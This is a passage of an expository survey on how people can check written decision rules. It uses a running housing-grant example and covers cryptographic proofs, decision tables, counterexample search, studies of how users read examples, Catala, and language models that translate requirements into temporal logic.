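The table simplifies some of these demands. The GDPR, for example, also requires an organisation to assess the risks before it begins extensive automated profiling with significant effects. That assessment might lead someone to check the system's rules, but the GDPR does not require searching for every case where they give the wrong result.

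The AI Act and *K.W. v. Armstrong* contain the clearest duties to test a system, but the Act may exclude rules written by people, and the Idaho formula in *K.W.* came from data. An agency that writes its own rules is therefore more likely to owe people an explanation of each decision than proof that the rules work as intended. Even if the Australian department had explained every automatic cancellation clearly and accurately, the cancellations would still have been unlawful.

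### Whether publishing the rules is enough

Publishing a program's source code would let anyone look for such faults, but Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publication is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding the program's owner to account.

Publishing a program's code is not enough for people to check its decisions. Even experts can miss what a program will do, and no general method can predict the behaviour of every program. The published code may also differ from the code that made the decisions, and the result may depend on something outside the code, such as a random number. For example, if an agency allocates visas by lottery, a dishonest official could run the program repeatedly until a friend wins, and nobody could detect this from the published code.

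Publication is not necessary, according to Kroll and colleagues, because cryptography can show that an agency followed fixed rules without revealing them:

1. Before deciding any cases, the agency publishes a "commitment", a string of characters calculated from its rules. Like a sealed envelope, it hides the rules but prevents the agency from changing them unnoticed.
2. With each decision, the agency supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing why. Here it shows that the decision follows from the sealed rules and the applicant's data.
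3. If a dispute arises, a court or regulator can order the agency to open the envelope and can check that the rules match the commitment.

This guarantees what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the agency fixed its rules in advance and applied the same ones to everyone. It would catch an official who makes exceptions for friends, but it would not reveal that the rules are bad. Robodebt could have supplied a valid proof for every debt, because it followed its averaging rule. Kroll and colleagues recognise this limit, and propose designing programs so that their owners can also prove that the rules have certain desirable properties. Somebody still has to decide which properties to require, and a council that never thought of childless homeowners would not have asked for a proof about them.

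The argument for keeping rules secret is strongest when people could exploit them. If a tax office published how it chooses returns for audit, people could adjust their returns to avoid an audit. The argument is weaker for rules about benefits. Someone who moves into rented accommodation after reading the rules for a housing grant may have done so because of the grant, but they do meet its conditions. People can lie about their circumstances, but the office can ask for a lease or a bank statement.

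Publishing a rule set lets people find out whether they qualify before they apply. Rules that determine someone's rights also work much like law, which citizens normally expect to be able to read. Outsiders can look for faults that the owners never considered, as researchers did with Stanford's vaccine formula, and they may know about circumstances that no official has encountered. However, publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the rules or that the owners will consider what they report.

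Kroll and colleagues' objection that code is hard to analyse is also weaker when the rules are as short as the housing grant's. Their point about mismatched code still applies, because a council could publish R1 to R3 and run something else, as Colorado did by accident when its programmers coded benefit rules wrongly. But if the rules are public, applicants can check their own decisions without cryptography by applying the rules to their answers and comparing the result with the council's letter.

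## Methods that make written rules easier to check

Anyone can look for faults in published rules, but the text alone is little help in finding them. Building example plans also made little difference in the second validation experiment. Other aids include simpler rules, software that searches or compares, and trials on real or invented cases. Researchers have tested only some of these aids on people, and rarely for approving a whole rule set.

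### Simpler rules and complete tables

The council could replace R1 to R3 with a single sentence: grant if the household has a low income, savings under the limit, and either a rented home or a child, and otherwise refuse. This gives the same decisions as checking R2 first. The sentence contains no conflict, because the council would have to decide that the savings limit takes priority before writing it.

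The sentence is harder to maintain, however. If R1 came from a programme for tenants and R3 from one for children, an official who wants to end one programme has to split the sentence back into separate rules. Deleting a rule would simplify the system further, but it would change who gets the grant. Without R3, low-income homeowners with a child would lose it.

A decision table lets the council check that the rules cover every case. A row that ignores k of the yes/no questions covers 2ᵏ cases. If no two rows cover the same case, a table for four questions is complete when its rows cover 16 cases in total.

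| Savings | Income | Rents | Child | Result | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| over | – | – | – | refuse | 8 |
| under | not low | – | – | refuse | 4 |
| under | low | yes | – | grant | 2 |
| under | low | no | yes | grant | 1 |
| under | low | no | no | refuse | 1 |

The count is misleading if rows overlap. In the original rules, R1 covers four cases, R2 eight and R3 four, which also adds up to 16. But those rules miss five cases and cover some of the others two or three times, so software has to check for overlaps before it counts.

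The last row of the table covers poor homeowners without children, whom the original rules refuse only by default. Whoever fills in the table has to write "refuse" in that row, and might then notice that the council meant to help these people. The layout experiments by Huysmans and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues don't show whether people would notice such a mistake, because the participants were using rules, not deciding whether to approve them.

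### Searching for a counterexample

Software can do the searching if a reviewer states a property, meaning something that must hold in every case. Suppose the council checks the rules in the order R1, R2, R3 and wants to be sure that no household with savings over the limit gets the grant. A program can turn the rules into a decision diagram, a compact series of tests that gives the same results:

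1. Is the income low? If not, refuse.
2. Does the household rent? If so, grant.
3. Are savings over the limit? If so, refuse.
4. Is there a child? If so, grant. If not, refuse.

Only two routes end in a grant. One ends at test 2, before the savings test, so a household with large savings can follow it. The program therefore reports a counterexample, such as a childless tenant with a low income and large savings. The other route passes through test 3, which stops anyone with large savings. The program has to examine two routes, while a reviewer working by hand would have to examine eight cases.

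The program Margrave uses such diagrams to check access-control policies, which are rules about who may see or change data. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) demonstrates it on a university's grading policy. Students may receive final grades, faculty may assign them, and nobody may do both.

The program Margrave first found a request to receive one grade and assign another at the same time. The policy allowed the first action and did not mention the second, so it allowed the whole request. The researchers added the assumption that each request contains only one action, and Margrave then found a person who was both a student and a member of faculty. They ruled that out too. Next, they gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty, and Margrave found that a student working as a teaching assistant could assign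 final grades. After they fixed this and let relatives of faculty take courses, it found a person who was both a member of faculty and a relative of one, such as a professor married to another professor. No search took longer than a hundredth of a second.

Three of the four repairs added an assumption and left the rules unchanged. These assumptions are part of the background knowledge that every such check relies on. If the university later hires one of its own students as a lecturer, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the policy has not changed.

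Fisler and colleagues also checked twelve properties of a policy from working software for managing academic conferences. Some of the errors they found came from their own model of the policy, but others appeared to be real bugs.

Margrave printed the student assistant's request as 10100011, with a key to the eight positions. The researchers acknowledge that end users would need something clearer, and they did not report testing whether administrators could use the results.

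### Which examples help people

A program that can find one counterexample can often find many, and it usually shows the first one it finds. Researchers have proposed more systematic ways to choose, such as showing the smallest. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017) tested these methods on people and found that most of the methods did not help.

In one test, 60 students in a university logic course worked on a program that frees a piece of computer memory once nothing refers to it. The program fails when pieces of memory refer to each other in a loop, because each one keeps the others in use. The students had to write a rule that bans loops of any length. One group saw only the smallest counterexamples, and the other saw only the largest.

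Many students found these examples frustrating, and 38 of the 60 switched back to the ordinary ones. Of the seven who kept the smallest examples, three wrote a correct rule. Another three banned only pieces of memory that refer to themselves, the kind of loop that the smallest examples showed. Of the 15 who kept the largest examples, two wrote a correct rule. So many students switched back that the groups are not comparable, but neither kind of example led many students to the general fault.

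The same could happen with the housing grant. An official who sees only the childless tenant with large savings might add a rule that refuses childless tenants with large savings. Tenants with a child and large savings would still get the grant.

Danas and colleagues also tested software that highlights the rules responsible for a result. The rules students received for a club of cats accidentally excluded the cat at its centre, and students could choose one of three repairs or none. For 28 students, the software highlighted all the rules that together made the exclusion inevitable. For 35 others, it highlighted only those that explained the exclusion in the example on the screen. The right repair was chosen by 79% of the first group and 66% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But six students in the second group and none in the first chose a repair that would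 have broken another part of the rules. The researchers suspect that the additional highlighting made students think about the rules as a whole.

The narrower highlights worked better for members of the public reading rules in plain English, who had to name the rule that forbade a given situation. For rules about an address book, 54% succeeded with the narrower highlights and 18% with the broader ones. For rules about grades, 73% and 43% did. The narrower highlights for the address book marked only one sentence, yet 46% of participants chose a different one. Narrower highlights may be better for finding the rule behind a result, and broader ones for changing it safely.

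The thesis *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* also found, in crowdsourced studies, that the smallest counterexamples helped in some situations and did harm in others. *The Power of "Why" and "Why Not"* (Nelson, Danas and colleagues, 2017) points out that any single example has a more basic limitation, because it shows what the rules make possible but leaves the user to work out what they make necessary.

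Showing people examples that break the rules may make written rules easier to check. In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) asked people to infer rules they had never seen from diagrams, such as ones of imaginary creatures that sing to each other at meals. Adding forbidden examples helped somewhat with all three sets of rules in the study, while showing several permitted examples at once had no clear effect. People who thought aloud guessed which rule a forbidden example broke, then checked their guess against the permitted examples. When there were too many possible rules to guess from, a carefully chosen pair of examples could help them find the right one.

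For the housing grant, such a pair might be two low-income families, each with a child and large savings. With the rules in the order R1, R2, R3, the family that rents gets the grant and the family that owns its home does not. A reviewer who sees the two cases side by side might ask why the savings limit applies only to homeowners.

### Listing what a change does

Reviewers often have to approve changes to existing rules. Software can help by listing every case in which the old and new versions give different results, without anyone having to state a property that the rules should satisfy.

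Suppose the council moves R2 to the top of the list. Two of the 16 decisions change, because the council now refuses low-income tenants with large savings, whether or not they have a child. If someone moves R2 to the bottom by mistake, one decision changes, and a low-income homeowner with a child and large savings now gets the grant. A text comparison would show only that a line had moved, but the list of changed decisions shows that the second edit weakened the savings limit.

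Margrave can produce such lists. When Fisler and colleagues compared the grading policy before and after the careless addition of teaching assistants, the program listed eight kinds of request that only the new version allowed. Four involved final grades, which the change should not have affected. A later thesis, *Margrave*, describes an improved program that can list all the consequences of a "seemingly innocent policy change".

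People benefit from this kind of comparison. In *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 107 people compared sets of if-then rules for automated homes to pick the set that met a stated goal. Some saw the rules alone or with differences in wording highlighted. Others saw situations in which the sets behaved differently, or general statements that were true of one set but not another.

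In one of the paper's examples, Alice wants her front door to stay locked whenever she is asleep or it is night. Her original rules relock the door only if both are true, so it can stay unlocked while she naps in the afternoon. She writes a second version that fixes this, and her mother suggests a third, which is worded differently but always does the same thing as the second. A text comparison of these two versions marks the differences in wording, while a comparison of outcomes shows no differences.

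For short rule sets, the wording was enough for people to choose correctly. For long and complex ones, significantly more people chose correctly when they saw differences in behaviour, and they took no longer. This is better evidence for a checking aid than most, because the experiment measured whether people reached the right answer. But the experimenters told people the goal, whereas a rule reviewer may have to work it out.

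Comparing two versions also can't reveal a fault they share. For example, poor childless homeowners never appear in the lists for the housing grant, because they don't get the grant under any order of the rules.

### Lawyers and programmers working on the same text

Some faults arise when a programmer turns a law into code. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed the programming language Catala to prevent them. Programmers include the text of the law in the source file and write the code for each provision next to its text. A lawyer can then work with the programmer to check each piece of code against the words it implements.

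Catala also lets programmers state a general rule first and exceptions later, as laws do. For the housing grant, "grant to low-income tenants" could be the general rule and the savings limit an exception, which would make it explicit that the limit takes priority. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing one. When the designers wrote the French rules on family benefits in Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation. This shows that the method can find real faults, but not how many faults a pair would miss.

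Programmers who work alone can disagree widely about even a simple law. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) asked 52 programmers to write software that enforces speed limits, and ran it on data from one car's commute of about an hour. Given the same speeds and limits, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. Programmers who got a legally reviewed specification still differed, but by less.

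Even people with legal training can turn the same law into different code. In *Encoding Legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had legally trained people encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Checking the code for consistent use of the programming language made their versions significantly more similar, but ambiguities in the Act still required legal judgement. Two coders may also agree because they made the same mistake.

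### Language models that translate and restate rules

Language models can turn an ordinary sentence into a formal rule and describe a formal rule in ordinary language. Several systems from 2026 use this to let people specify behaviour over time without reading temporal logic.

One approach is to ask questions about a requirement before translating it into a formula. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing details and ambiguous phrases. If an official wrote that the office must decide "soon" after an application, such a system could prompt the official to specify how soon, and whether the time starts when the form arrives or when the last document does. On two standard collections of requirements, the system produced correct formulas 13 to 14 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. Human evaluators judged that it clarified 94% of defective requirements.

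Another approach is to show people what the formula means and let them correct it. In Ye and Yin (2026), *Feedback Makes Perfect*, one requirement is that a projector room's blind stay closed for the next five minutes. A model's first formula required the blind to be closed only at some moment during that time. A second step exposed the error by restating the formula in plain language, and after a correction the model replaced "eventually" with "always". The restating step receives only the formula. If it also received the original request, it might describe what the user wanted instead of what the formula requires.

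Ye and Yin tested seven models on 500 requirements. The four strongest got 81 to 89% of the formulas right on the first attempt and 98 to 99% after corrections. Other language models stood in for the user and decided when to accept a formula. Experts examined 634 accepted formulas and found 629 correct.

Real people took part in 280 further sessions and accepted a formula in 202 of them (72%). In the 160 sessions that used the four strongest models, they accepted a formula 154 times. An acceptance counted whether or not the formula was right, so these figures don't show how well people noticed errors.

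Another of Ye and Yin's experiments shows that this method depends on noticing errors. They made the automated judge wrongly accept 10% of faulty formulas. With one mid-sized model, the system then appeared to succeed on 92% of requirements, but the share of correct formulas fell from 76% to 62.5%. Each round of corrections is another chance for the judge to accept a faulty formula. If each round carries an independent 10% risk, the judge has a 41% chance of accepting one when the model produces five faulty formulas in a row (1 − 0.9⁵).

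Systems can also refuse to answer when a translation looks doubtful. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) translates each request into a formula several times, checks how often the results agree, and compares a restatement of the formula with the request. It then uses examples with known answers to set a threshold that limits how often the system accepts a wrong formula.

The limit applies to all requests, including those the system declines. With a limit of 5%, the system may accept up to 50 wrong formulas for every 1,000 requests. That is at most about 6% of the accepted formulas if it accepts 900, but up to a quarter if it accepts only 200. The guarantee holds only on average, and only for requests similar to the examples.

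Explanations and pictures might help people judge a formula for themselves. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements five times each and explain which phrase each part of the formula came from. They also discuss a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Newcomb and Ochoa judged the 450 formulas themselves, so they tested the models' translations, not what a layperson learns from an explanation or timeline. A model that writes a formula and its explanation together could also get the formula wrong but explain the correct one.

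A reviewer can compare a restated rule, such as "the blind is closed throughout the next five minutes", with what they asked for, but even a perfect restatement won't show whether they asked for too little. In the capture-the-flag game, a faithful restatement of "reach the flag and avoid the red players" would match the request exactly, even though nobody had asked the player to bring the flag home.

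### Checking rules that a model wrote

When Clancey's team could not see why a MYCIN rule was there, they could at least ask the people who wrote it. If a language model drafts the housing rules, a reviewer may have nobody to ask whether the gap for childless homeowners was deliberate. The model can generate a reason on request, but that reason may not be why it wrote the rule.

People who write rules themselves have to think about some of the cases the rules will cover. An official who asks a model for rules to "help poor households without reserves" can skip this step, and may read the model's rules without having decided what should happen to homeowners or people who share a flat.

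Models can produce more rules than anyone can check by hand. Software can find conflicts among them, but somebody has to decide how to resolve each one.

Using other models as reviewers helps catch some errors. In one of Ye and Yin's tests, three models voted on whether restated formulas matched the original requests, and the system caught 150 of 151 faulty formulas. The one it missed combined "and" and "or" in the wrong way. A majority accepted that formula, so at least two models made the same mistake. The risk of a shared mistake is probably greater when one model writes the rules, the explanation and the tests, because a single misunderstanding can affect all three.

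### Tests, trial runs and monitoring

The council can write test cases before anyone drafts the rules. Officials describe some households, agree on the right decision for each, and later run the rules on them. Here are four such tests for the order R1, R2, R3:

| Household | Decision the council wants | Result of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, rents, no child, small savings | grant | grant |
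| Low income, rents, child, large savings | refuse | **grant** |
| Low income, owns home, no child, small savings | grant | **refuse** |
| Income not low, rents, child, small savings | refuse | refuse |

It makes sense to write the tests before seeing the system's answers, because people who have seen an answer may keep their own close to it, as in the apartment experiments. The four tests reveal two faults, but only because somebody thought of the households that expose them.

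A trial run applies new rules to past cases, so people don't have to invent test cases. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in a simulated home. Thirty people spent 84 hours trying to repair rules that were almost right, such as ones that kept a room bright but sometimes opened the shades while people were asleep.

One group worked without help. A second group marked moments in the home's history when a device had done the wrong thing. For a third group, the software inferred such moments from times when someone had manually reversed an automatic action. For the second and third groups, the software then suggested repairs to the rules and showed what each repair would have done in the past. People without the tools often failed to fix the rules, and those with either tool succeeded significantly more often. The study doesn't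 show how much of the improvement came from seeing the effects on past events, because the software also wrote the repairs.

Past cases can leave out the people the rules exclude. If poor childless homeowners know they don't qualify for the housing grant, few will apply, so a trial run on last year's applications will include few of them.

Monitoring a running system can reveal faults that reading the rules would not, such as the changed drug code in the Boston hospital. The simplest method is to count how often each rule applies and raise an alarm when the number changes suddenly. This would probably have detected the failure of the lead test alert soon after it happened.

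The number of amiodarone alerts declined gradually, which is harder to detect. If a count falls by 1% a week, a program that compares each week with the one before may never raise an alarm, although the count is about 41% lower after a year. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would reveal the decline. But comparing counts over time can't find a rule that was wrong from the first day, because its count may never change.

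### Stating the right property

All these methods depend on someone knowing what the rules should do. A test case needs a correct answer, and a list of changed decisions helps only if the reader can recognise an unwanted change. Someone also has to define what counts as a counterexample before anyone can search for one.

It is easy to check too few properties. If the council only checks that nobody with large savings gets the grant, rules that refuse every applicant will pass, so it also needs a property about who must get the grant. Fisler and colleagues included such a property for the grading policy, requiring that all faculty be able to assign grades. They also note that lists of properties are rarely complete.

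The council might require that every low-income household with savings under the limit gets the housing grant. A program checking the rules against this requirement would immediately return the childless homeowner as a counterexample. The rules are wrong if the council wants to help every low-income household with little savings, but the requirement is wrong if it wants to help only those with rent to pay or children to support. The program cannot determine which of these the council wants.
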